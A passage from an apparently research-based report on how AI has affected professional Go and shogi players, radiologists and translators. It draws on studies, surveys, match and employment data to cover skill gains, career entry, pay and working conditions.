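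Lee has a stronger case on openings. Many games begin with standard corner sequences called joseki, some of them centuries old. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied about 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played before strong programs became public, and up to 37% afterwards. The strongest players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021 the ten most popular patterns accounted for 67% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth.

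Play can become both more novel and less varied because one study follows the sequence of moves over the whole board and the other looks at a single corner. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed in Lantz's *Go Lives*, says that KataGo's games showed players they could break off any standard sequence partway and play elsewhere. Professionals now choose from fewer corner patterns but combine them in new ways. They also spend less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where they can no longer rely on prepared moves.

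Go professionals' gains from AI differed by age and country. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals, from the first 30 moves of each game played from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when a program stronger than the best humans first became public, the average professional move reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older players, and teenagers improved most. Chinese and South Korean players improved more than Japanese players, whose country had shown much less interest in AlphaGo.

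Among the customer-support agents described earlier, the least skilled gained most from AI. In Go, young players gained most, but the best players changed their openings more than the weakest professionals did. A support agent can send a suggested reply without knowing why it works, whereas a Go player who copies an opening has to find the next moves alone.

### Learning from programs that show their analysis

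AlphaGo's victory by itself taught professionals very little. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move they calculated

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

where V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move leaves the player with a 55% chance and the player's own move leaves 52%, the gap is 3 points. The average gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee. It began to fall clearly only after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out, followed by study tools built on programs like it. Most of the improvement was in the first 50 moves.

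The likely reason is that players could see only AlphaGo's moves. DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself and then retired the program. Players couldn't check how it would have responded if the opponent had answered differently, so they argued about the reasons for its moves. With the open programs, a player can load one of their own games and see the estimated chance of winning after every move, along with alternative moves and the predicted play after each. Players who disagree with the program can try their own idea and see what goes wrong.

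Military service allows a comparison between players with and without ready access to the new programs. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and professionals in the army could play at most one official game a month and had little chance to study with the programs. Their moves did not improve, while players with access reduced their gap by 0.28 points relative to them after the open programs appeared (standard error 0.09). Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of the open programs, the difference was only 0.08 (standard error 0.13). Military service before AlphaGo had no significant effect on the quality of players' moves, so service alone does not explain the result.

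Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned because they could see the program's reasoning. But the open programs also gave every professional a practice partner that was always available, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The programs also do not explain their moves in words. One leading player told MIT Technology Review that the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Players therefore have to work out for themselves why a recommended move is good. The strongest players are best able to do this, which may be why they changed their openings most.

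*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the game has also become harder to play. The study represents each position as a network of groups of stones and contested areas. Two of these are strongly linked when the same move would change the prospects of both. The study measures the tension of the whole position by λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is high when many parts of the board depend on each other. If three groups are all linked to one another with strength w, λ₁ is 2w. If one group becomes safe and drops out, only one link remains and λ₁ falls to w.

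In professional Go games between 1980 and 2026, tension was fairly steady until 2007, then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its old level. Ordinary improvement does not explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as skill rises. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, as the strongest programs do, but they still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates remain low. AI cannot be the whole cause, because the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo, when Go programs still played like amateurs. The sample is also small, with only about 150 games in each four-year period.

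These studies measure how well people play, but not whether they enjoy the game as much as before. A more demanding game might suit someone who likes hard problems but disappoint someone who used to enjoy inventing openings.

### Talent and age in shogi

The shogi study is more directly about careers. Yamamura and Hayashi collected professional games from 1968 to 2019 and divided them into three periods: before computers, computer databases (1990 to 2012) and strong AI (2013 to 2019). They estimated how a player's chance of winning depended on the age, debut age and rating of both the player and the opponent. They used a young professional debut as a sign of innate ability. The average player turns professional at about 21, but everyone who held the Meijin title in those years had done so as a teenager.

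The gap between players who had started late and those who had started early was smaller in the AI period than in the database period, so AI seems to have made up for some of the difference in talent. But age mattered more. Each additional year cut a player's chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points in the AI period, with no sign of levelling off, whereas in earlier periods the decline had slowed as players grew older. The decline steepened only for players who had turned professional by 20, the group the study treats as most gifted. Experience now goes out of date much faster because standard moves become established sooner. Akira Watanabe, a holder of several major titles, said this used to take about ten years and now takes a day.

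According to the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun* (2026), Lee has said that AI widened the differences between Go players because the best ones use it better. The shogi results are compatible with this, because the gap narrowed among players of the same age but widened between generations. Shogi ratings in 2018 and 2019 also formed two clusters where there had been one, perhaps because only some players used AI well.

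Age at debut is an imperfect measure of talent, because it also reflects good coaching and parents' support. The AI period also covers only seven years, so all the older players in it had learned the game without strong programs. Their steep decline may be limited to the one generation that had to relearn its openings, in which case today's young professionals will decline more slowly as they age.

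Yamamura and Hayashi also write that AI leads players to retire earlier, but they inferred this from the faster decline in results and did not compare retirement ages. It is unlikely as a general rule because, by their own description, the number of professionals stays constant, with four joining and four leaving each year. If there were 160 professionals, the average career would last 160 / 4 = 40 years, however strong the programs became. If some players retired earlier, others would have to stay longer. Also, only 7 of the 301 professionals in the data retired before 45 because of weak results.

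### Entrants, players and prize money

The fixed number of places also hides any effect on people deciding whether to enter the profession. Future shogi professionals train in the Shoreikai, a league that promotes two players every six months and requires anyone not promoted by age 26 to leave. If AI discouraged half of all applicants, there would still be four new professionals a year. The effect would show only in the number of applicants, or later in weaker play by newcomers.

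No good record of applicants to become shogi trainees is available. Yamamura and Hayashi report 30 to 40 candidates at the annual entrance examination, of whom 10% to 20% pass, and about 200 trainees in all. These figures are inconsistent, because at most eight candidates would pass each year, and even if each stayed for 15 years there would be only 120 trainees. The figures also give no trend over time, so the shogi data cannot be used to determine whether AI discouraged young people from applying.

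Chess doesn't restrict entry in this way. Teenagers enter international competition and drop out freely, so discouragement could show up in the number of players. The evidence that people still want to play is strong but indirect. Shin and colleagues cite a report from Chess.com, a website where people play each other, that it was closing more than 500 accounts a day in 2020 for cheating using chess programs. More than two decades after Deep Blue, many people were evidently still playing, and some cared enough about beating other humans to cheat. This evidence doesn't show how many talented teenagers decided against a professional career.

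Korean Go shows signs of decline, but there is no reliable measurement. *A new era for go* (Kim, 2016), published during Lee's match against AlphaGo, repeats a claim that 5% to 10% of South Koreans played regularly, especially retirees. If so, the game was already short of young players before AlphaGo. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) wrote that Go became even more popular in South Korea after the match, though he was writing for Google's blog. *Artisan behind Korea's legendary baduk boards* (Park, 2026) profiles a craftsman whose company has 70% of the domestic market for Go boards, and reports that demand is moving online while his sons expand exports. That could mean fewer people in South Korea play, or that more of them play on their phones.

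AI has attracted some people to the profession. Women had long been kept out of the elite training circles where men studied together, and AI gave them a training partner of the same quality. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that several women have now reached the finals of major international tournaments for the first time.

The top prizes in Go have remained large after ten years of superhuman programs. Choi and colleagues put the South Korean player Shin Jin-seo's 2020 prize winnings at $920,754, and The Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics* reports that he won more than 1 billion won in each of the four years to 2023. The Maxim Cup, a South Korean tournament for 9-dan players, paid its winner 50 million won in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily, and 70 million in 2025, according to the newspaper's report on that year's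 final. The winner of the LG Cup, an international tournament, received 300 million won in June 2026, according to Star News Korea (2026). Sponsors decide these sums, which show little about what an average professional earns.

### Why people still pay to watch humans

In 1996 a middle-ranking shogi professional, Shuji Sato, said he could only pray that AI would never beat professionals, because demand for them would disappear. Yamamura and Hayashi report that AI instead made professional shogi more popular, although they give no audience figures. One reason is that broadcasts can now show each player's chance of winning, so people who cannot judge a position can still follow the game. In China, the Go champion Ke Jie said after AlphaGo's victory that it could not beat him. His following on the social network Weibo grew from 18,000 to 420,000 in less than a week, according to The World of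 Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017). This short-term growth does not show whether those people kept watching Go.

A match in July 2026 suggests that spectators want an uncertain result. Shin Jin-seo, by then the world's top player, faced KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. According to Lantz's interview with Morse, wealthy South Korean fans paid for the match and plan to hold one every year. Programs win about 90% of casual games in which professionals get the same head start. The sponsors used the handicap to make the result uncertain again, and they hope to adjust the conditions each year to keep it uncertain.

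People watch a game to see what the players will do under pressure. Digital Watch mentions the personalities, mistakes and comebacks that fans enjoy. Programs play better moves, but that is not what the audience wants to see. In 2020, a 13-year-old Go professional secretly used a program during an online tournament game and later confessed. Over the first 50 moves, she gave up an average of 1.02 points of winning chance per move, compared with 2.35 in her other games. In most jobs, an employer would welcome a tool that cut mistakes by more than half, but here it ruined the game because the spectators and her opponent wanted her own moves.

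This protection depends on whether customers would pay as much for an identical result if they knew a machine had produced it. Chess spectators would not, but a company that needs a contract translated probably would, and so would a patient who needs a scan read correctly. Most skilled workers are paid for results that are useful to people who did not watch them work. Where customers want only the result, a machine that produces it more cheaply competes directly with the worker. Some customers also want a human to be involved, such as a patient who wants an accurate diagnosis and wants to hear it from a doctor.

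Even where audiences prefer human players, they support very few of them. Japan had 301 professional shogi players in total over 52 years. Attention also goes mainly to the best players, so a profession that came to depend on spectators could support only a small part of its present workforce.

The rules of games also preserve human skill. Players may study with AI but must compete without it, so they have to understand what they learn. Choi and colleagues contrast this with using a calculator, which makes arithmetic faster but may leave the user worse at it. Most workplaces do not require people to work without AI, and a translator or programmer who can use it all day has less reason to keep practising without it. The improvement among Go professionals may therefore not carry over to other professions.

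Some Go players also do practical work, such as teaching. Lee ran an academy that taught the game to children after he retired. Parents who pay for lessons want their child to improve, and a free program that can analyse every game the child plays may do part of a teacher's job. Players who make their living by teaching are therefore less protected from AI than champions are.

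## Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Patients seldom meet the person who reads their scan, so radiologists lack the protection that spectators give chess players. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than humans within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

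There were good reasons to believe Hinton. Scans are digital files, much of reading them is pattern recognition, and a model can learn from old scans and their diagnoses. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. Timing mattered too, because a radiology residency, the training that follows medical school, often takes five or six years. A doctor who began in 2016 would finish at about the time Hinton expected machines to be ahead.

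In his advice, he drew a conclusion about jobs from a forecast about machines. The conclusion follows only if reading scans is most of what radiologists do and doctors would not order many more scans once reading them became cheap.

### What medical students said

AI has discouraged some medical students from choosing radiology. In March 2018, Bo Gong of the University of British Columbia and colleagues surveyed students at all 17 Canadian medical schools, and 322 replied. Ridley reports in *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* that 70 of them ranked radiology first among specialties, and 84 said they would do so if AI were not a consideration. AI had therefore deterred 14 of the 84, or one in six. Among the 133 students who ranked radiology in their top three, 29% expected AI to replace radiologists, but 68% expected it to reduce demand for them.

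An American survey in early 2020 gave almost the same result. Of 463 students, 21.4% would have ranked radiology first without AI and 17.7% did so with AI in mind, according to Health Imaging, a relative drop of 17%, or again about one in six. Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* overstates this as one in six American medical students. The drop is one in six of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first, or about 17 people in this sample. Both samples also seem to contain too many students interested in radiology, since about a fifth of respondents ranked it first, whereas only 5% or 6% of American final-year students apply to it.

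Atalay, Baird and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on Residency Selection by Medical Students*, avoided some of this problem by surveying all students at one American medical school, with response rates of 72% in 2017 and 54% in 2021. In both years, 23% of students said they would not consider diagnostic radiology because new technology would make it obsolete. In the one class that answered both times, the share who expected technology to reduce radiologists' job prospects rose from 50% to 71%, but the share who ruled out the specialty rose only from 20% to 23%. Many students evidently came to expect fewer jobs without ruling out radiology. The 23% figure is also a poor measure of how many applicants radiology lost, because most of these students would have chosen another specialty anyway.

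*Medical students concerned about AI's impact on radiology*, by Yee, summarises a review in which Amir Hassankhani and colleagues pooled 21 studies found in March 2023. Of the respondents, 22.4% said that AI made them less likely to choose radiology. About 43% of medical students thought AI threatened the job market, compared with 6% of radiology residents and practising radiologists. The reviewers attribute this difference to students' inexperience. It could also arise because students who fear AI don't become radiologists, and because people who have spent years on the training have reasons to think it worthwhile.

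The wording of survey questions affects the answers. About half of nearly 500 British students said AI made them less likely to consider radiology, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology*. Ridley's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?* reports that nearly half of about 150 members of American radiology interest groups felt less enthusiastic about the field because of AI. These figures are much higher than those from questions about students' first choice.

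The latest survey, which the medical-imaging company RT Medical reported on its blog in 2026, covers 401 Canadian medical students and residents. Of all respondents, 2.5% called AI extremely influential in their choice of specialty, and 35% said it had no influence. Among those drawn to radiology, 33% said AI had discouraged them, 13% said it had encouraged them and 33% reported no influence. The blog also says that 91% of this group felt AI had influenced their thinking, so the figures must come from at least two differently worded questions. Respondents who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were 50% less likely to be interested in the specialty. RT Medical concludes that this belief alone redirects careers, but the causation could run the other way, because students with no interest in radiology have little reason to look into the evidence against the belief.

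### What students did

Data on American residency places are a good check on these answers. Students apply in the autumn, interview, and rank the programmes they would accept. In March an algorithm run by the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) assigns them to places. The table combines figures from the NRMP and APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. Applicants are people who ranked at least one programme of the main type, which starts in the second year after medical school. Places cover all diagnostic radiology programmes, and the last column shows how many the algorithm left empty.

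| Year of match | Applicants | Places | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,603 | 1,099 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,520 | 1,117 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,480 | 1,146 | 35 |
| 2021 | – | 1,139 | 17 |
| 2022 | – | 1,155 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2,014 | 1,176 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,880 | 1,186 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,759 | 1,236 | 20 |
| 2026 | 1,741 | 1,268 | 30 |

The applicant counts for 2019, 2020 and 2026 come from the NRMP's *Results and Data 2019 Main Residency Match* (2019), *Advance Data Tables 2020 Main Residency Match* (2020) and *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). The 2018 count comes from *2019 Match Data* (2019), a thread on a forum for medical students.

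Hinton's advice did not immediately drive students away from radiology. *Resident Physicians' Perceptions of Diagnostic Radiology and the Declining Interest*, based on a 2017 survey, reports that interest had already been falling for about a decade, since long before students had reason to worry about AI. *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, found that competition for places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after he spoke. The number of applicants then fell by 8% in two years, at about the time of the first Canadian and American surveys. If AI was really turning away one in six, other factors soon outweighed its effect, because the number of applicants rose by 36% between 2020 and 2023, to a record.

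RT Medical (2026) reported that the number of radiology applicants had fallen by 14% since the 2023 peak. The figure is correct (the number fell from 2,014 to 1,741), although the blog wrongly describes them as applicants to first-year programmes. APDR found a similar fall of 15.5% in a wider count of everyone who applied, while total applications to all specialties fell by only about 2%, so the drop is specific to radiology. The 2023 peak was an all-time high, and the 2026 total is still 18% above that of 2020. Among final-year students at American MD-granting schools, the share applying to radiology was 4.9% in 2019, 5.9% in 2023 and 5.0% in 2026.

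The average diagnostic radiology programme received 947 applications in 2023 and 639 in 2026, a third fewer. The drop is less alarming than it looks, because much of it came from a new system that lets applicants flag the programmes they most want. With it, each applicant sends out fewer applications.

The number of people entering radiology kept growing. Programmes filled 1,238 places in 2026, about 14% more than in 2018. As in shogi, places are limited, so interest can fall without reducing the number of entrants, but there is no clear sign that entrants have become weaker. MD seniors, usually the most successful applicants, took 69% of the main programmes' places in both 2019 and 2026.

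### Why pay and demand rose

Radiologists are scarcer and better paid than when Hinton spoke. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives their average income in 2025 as $520,000, the second highest of any American medical specialty and 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey by the medical news site Medscape with an average of $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year. That implies about $524,000 in 2024, so Mousa's figure is probably for that year. American consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the 48% increase is roughly 11% after inflation.

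In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years, but their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The American population is ageing, and more people have health insurance.

Faster reading also encourages doctors to order more scans. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital this raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT. Yet scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. The median time to get an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38, so doctors found uses for scans that had previously been too slow to be worth ordering.

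AI has also done less in hospitals than in tests. Most models look for one finding in one kind of image. About 60% cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans radiologists read. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, where machines and records differ. Of the models whose developers reported their test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

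An earlier generation of software did much better in tests than in practice. American regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998 after promising trials, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, doctors at the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. In 2018 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, stopped paying extra for it.

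Liability and payment rules keep a doctor involved even where a model works well. Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear software errors more than human ones because one fault in a program can harm thousands of patients. Many policies cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer offers a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Medicare pays for a scan only if a physician makes the final reading.

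Reading scans is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had halved reading time, it would have freed 18% of the working day. The same staff could have handled 22% more work (1 / 0.82 = 1.22), less than the 25% growth in caseloads. This argument is weaker for radiologists who work from home and read scans all day, and one reader of Mousa's article thinks the 2012 study misses this group. For someone who spends 90% of the day reading, the same tool would raise capacity by 82%.

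Growing demand has not made the work more pleasant. Jeff Chang, a doctor who read 150 to 200 studies a night before founding an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists handle more scans every year for less money per scan and "get really, really burnt out". Part of the pay rise therefore makes up for a heavier workload. Chang's software writes the conclusions section of reports and saves radiologists close to an hour a shift.

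### How far the cobweb model fits

Radiology applications fit the cobweb model fairly well, in which students crowd into a profession when its prospects look good and avoid it when they look bad. Interest fell steeply in the 1990s and was high in the 2000s, according to Radiology Business' *This year's radiology match was the most competitive since 2001* (2023). It then sank until the mid-2010s and peaked in 2023. Francis Deng, a radiologist who studies the match, suggests that competition itself drives part of the cycle. In 2023 only about 67% of applicants got a radiology place, which put off people who would have applied to radiology as a backup. In Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), Deng predicted that they would return once they noticed that competition had eased, but also thought that hype about AI had deterred some. If Deng is right, the chance of getting a place helps drive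 the cycle in radiology, as starting salaries do in Freeman's model.

The model fits radiology less well than engineering. Radiology programmes fix their places in advance, so a rush of applicants leads to rejections rather than the glut of graduates seen in engineering. Hospitals are short of radiologists today because the number of scans grew faster than the number of training places, not because AI scared students away. Even in 2020, the worst year, the matching algorithm left only 35 of 1,146 places empty, and other candidates can take such places in a second round.

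Recent applicants have not closely followed market signals. By Deng's method, the chance of a place rose from 67% in 2023 to 81% in 2025 and about 85% in 2026, and pay was also rising. If students weighed pay and the chance of a place as in the model, more should have applied, but the total number of applicants fell by another 1% in 2026. Students may be slow to react, or they may expect the career to be worth less by the time they qualify, as students who look ahead would if they believed Hinton. The number of MD seniors applying rose slightly in 2026, from 1,038 to 1,050, so Deng's reversal may have begun.

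Hospitals could still set off a true cobweb cycle. They raised the number of training places by 7% between 2024 and 2026 in response to the shortage. Those doctors will qualify in the early 2030s, and if AI is reading many scans on its own by then, the expansion will have come at the wrong time.

### Whether Hinton was only early

People who believe that AI will replace radiologists can reply that all of this evidence comes from years when AI could do only part of the job. Hinton has since retreated, saying that the 2016 remarks concerned only image analysis and that radiologists will work with AI. The forecast has held up fairly well for image analysis. In benchmark tests, several companies' models now detect hundreds of diseases faster and more accurately than radiologists do. Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, an article from McGill University, describes ChestLink,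 the first system that regulators cleared to report normal chest X-rays with no human involved. ChestLink caught up to 99.8% of critical findings, compared with 72% to 93% for radiologists. That comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because a system that reports only the clearly normal scans and passes every doubtful one to a doctor will miss very little.

AI was still saving radiologists little time in 2026. In *Week in Review*, Yee (2026) mentioned a study in which AI helped readers flag more nodules in lung scans but did not shorten the reading. One person interviewed for Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) compared the tools to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as ordinary cars. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary written with Patrick O'Donnell, Jones (2026) reported in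 November that radiologists were still in demand and that the San Francisco Bay Area was short about 600 of the technologists who take the images.

Some of the reasons radiologists have kept their jobs may last longer than others. Broader models could solve the engineering problem of narrow models failing in new hospitals, and much of the evidence of those failures is several years old or concerns far simpler software. Better engineering would not change the payment and liability rules, but governments and insurers could, and the Delve article urges policymakers to act. Growing demand for scans protects radiologists only while a person has to read each one. If software could sign reports for most scans, hospitals could order twice as many without hiring anyone. Radiologists would still have the rest of their job, including caring for patients. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas who performs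 procedures, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer "can't hold a patient's hand when they're crying".

Students who ignored Hinton in 2016 did well. Someone who started medical school that year and went into radiology has just finished training, or is about to, and can choose from thousands of vacancies paying over half a million dollars a year. But students who matched into radiology in March 2026 will qualify in 2031 or 2032 and may hope to work for another thirty years, so they need the rules and the technical limits to last much longer than they have so far.

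## Translators

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because a doctor has to sign each report. Most translation has no such rule, so a company can publish a machine translation of a user manual without anyone checking it. Translators have also competed with machines for longer than most office workers. Google Translate appeared in 2006, became a phone app in 2010 and switched to neural networks in 2016. ChatGPT followed in 2022. Writing the first version of a translation used to be the main part of the job, but machines now do this for many texts. People check the machine's version and still handle the texts and conversations that clients won't trust to software.

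### Translator jobs since 2010

Google Translate reached all of the United States at once, so there is no untouched region to compare with the rest. In a 2025 study, the Oxford economists Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey instead compared 695 local labour markets that used the app to different degrees, measuring interest in it through Google searches. After 2010, translator employment grew more slowly where people used the app most, as would be expected if the app replaces translators.

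That comparison could mislead. A city with many recent immigrants probably has more Google Translate users and also more work for interpreters, which would hide any jobs lost to the app. A city whose foreign trade is shrinking might lose translators whatever software people use. The economists therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that influences how much a city uses the app but has no other link to its translators, and placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. The negative relationship held up after both checks.

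Frey estimates the loss at about 28,000 jobs that would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), lecture notes on the study, gives the underlying estimate that each 1% increase in use of the app reduced the growth of translator employment by 0.7 percentage points. For example, suppose the number of translators in a city would have grown by 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100. If use of the app rises by 5% more than expected, growth falls by 3.5 points to 6.5%, and the city ends up with 1,065 translators.

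To help judge the total, the table combines official counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, the 2010 edition of the same page, and figures for 2016 and 2023 reported by Slator, a news site on the language industry.

| Year | Jobs | Median pay of employees | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58,400 | $43,300 | 83,000 by 2020 |
| 2016 | 68,200 | $46,120 | 80,300 by 2026 |
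| 2023 | 78,300 | $57,090 | – |
| 2025 | 73,900 | $60,170 | 75,400 by 2035 |

Translator jobs grew by 19,900 between 2010 and 2023. With the 28,000 additional jobs in the study's estimate, growth would have been 82% over those 13 years, while forecasters in 2010 expected 42% over ten years. The estimate therefore looks high, although the study used a different government survey, which may not count the same people.

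The official count of translators and interpreters has fallen by 4,400 since 2023. Almost all of the fall was among the self-employed, whose number dropped from about 25,100 in 2023 (32% of the total) to about 20,700 in 2025 (28%). The pay figures exclude the self-employed. Even among employees, median pay rose by 39% over 15 years, while American consumer prices rose by nearly half. All these figures combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech.

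*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research on freelance marketplaces in which translators completed fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT's release, because AI substituted for their work. Web developers, whose work it complemented, completed more jobs and earned more. Highly rated freelancers in exposed occupations also lost work, though the losses were not always statistically significant. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* found an earlier drop on one platform after Google's switch to neural networks, with a larger drop for standardised texts than for creative ones.

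Llanos-Paredes and Frey also studied job adverts in other occupations. Where people used machine translation more, employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German skills weakened, though less in IT and engineering. Jobs that required these skills used to be an alternative for language graduates who didn't become translators.

### Correcting a machine's draft

Translators call the new form of their work post-editing. An agency or client runs the original through a translation program and sends the translator both texts. The translator compares their meaning sentence by sentence and corrects the draft's mistakes, terminology and tone. According to Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators*, clients pay a fraction of the normal price and often use the corrections to train the program.

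Translators usually charge by the word, and discounts on that rate began before AI could write well. About 25 years ago, agencies adopted translation memory, software that stores old translations and suggests them for similar sentences. Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary* (2025) recalls that developers said these tools would only assist translators, and describes how they led to lower rates. Agencies could argue that a sentence the software had already supplied was worth less. They can extend that argument to every sentence when translators post-edit, or correct, a machine translation of the whole text.

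Checking an AI draft properly can be harder than translating. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, said it was "two or three times harder" than pure translation, for half the pay. A translator who charges 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour earns $40 an hour. At 5 cents a word, she has to check 800 words an hour to earn the same. If she checks as slowly as she used to translate, she earns $20. She therefore earns more by skimming, but AI drafts read so smoothly that she will miss errors if she does.

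Translators' situation partly resembles that of inventory clerks, whose numbers grew while their pay fell. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2026) reports interviews in which translators complained of competition from unqualified people using AI. According to a 2026 industry report, China had about 6.9 million translators, 0.9% more than a year earlier, although the industry's output fell in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because careful post-editing of machine translations still takes a skilled translator, though many clients can't tell whether they got one.

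### Satisfaction, autonomy and leaving

*Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of how post-editing affects working life. It analyses 381 replies from members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), collected in August and September 2024 with a grant from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Post-editing made up 23.5% of the average respondent's work, and a third of respondents did none.

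Respondents rated their enjoyment of post-editing at 2.36 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 is neutral. Those who did more of it reported lower wellbeing and less fair pay. They also felt less control over their work, a poorer match between the work and their skills, and weaker ties with other translators. These three correspond closely to autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in self-determination theory. It is unclear from the survey which came first. Translators who are short of better work may accept post-editing, and they would have felt less in control anyway. Translators with more direct clients, who don't depend on agencies, reported more control and were less willing to post-edit.

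Two-thirds of the respondents expected to remain translators for at least five years. Those who enjoyed their work overall were more likely to expect this, but enjoying post-editing made no significant difference. Of the 212 who answered an open question, 30 were considering a change of career, mostly because of low rates or too little work. These are stated intentions, and the respondents were on average 54 years old with 20 years' experience. The survey also missed translators who had already given up and let their membership lapse.

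In *Love's labour's found?*, Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) found the same mixture of discontent and attachment among 216 British freelancers, recruited in October 2023 through ITI and the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL). Respondents were strongly dissatisfied with their earnings and prospects, but most still found the work fulfilling. One called it a "labour of love", and another said it had "stopped feeling challenging or meaningful". Penet and colleagues worry that this attachment hides how bad conditions have become. People with a calling put up with falling pay for longer, so the number who stay is a poor guide to how the profession is doing.

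Mao and Zheng, of Durham University, studied what happens when translators choose to use AI. In spring 2025 they interviewed 41 translators, 39 of them Chinese. About half reported falling rates, tighter deadlines and less work, but 63% said AI had barely disturbed their professional identity, while 24% said it had eroded it. Some felt freer than in ordinary post-editing because they could write the instructions and reshape the draft. Novices more often felt diminished, and interviewees' descriptions of themselves included "word babysitters". In a further survey of 268 translators who used AI, those who understood it better were less dissatisfied. But the statistical model explained only 8.5% of the variation in dissatisfaction, and the survey excluded 84 people who didn't use AI, who may include the people most unhappy with it.

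The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) reports that more than a third of the translators who replied had lost work to generative AI, and over 40% had seen their income fall. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) reports 787 respondents, but that number seems to include writers and illustrators, so the percentages for translators would be based on fewer people.

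### Who still enters the profession

Four Chinese translators interviewed in an article on the news site Huxiu (2026) say beginners no longer have a way to build a career. Agencies used to give newcomers cheap, simple texts to learn on. Machines now draft those texts, the remaining work pays as little as 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters, and clients who pay well want years of experience. One of the four, who had a gift for interpreting, took another job and regrets it. Four people can't represent a whole profession, but their account matches the American payroll records on young workers.

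Professional bodies in Europe attract few young people. About 29% of the ITI respondents were 60 or older, compared with about 10% of British workers. ELIA, an association of language companies, notes that people under 30 "remain significantly underrepresented" in the industry's European survey. Associations tend to attract established professionals, so some of this imbalance would exist in any year.

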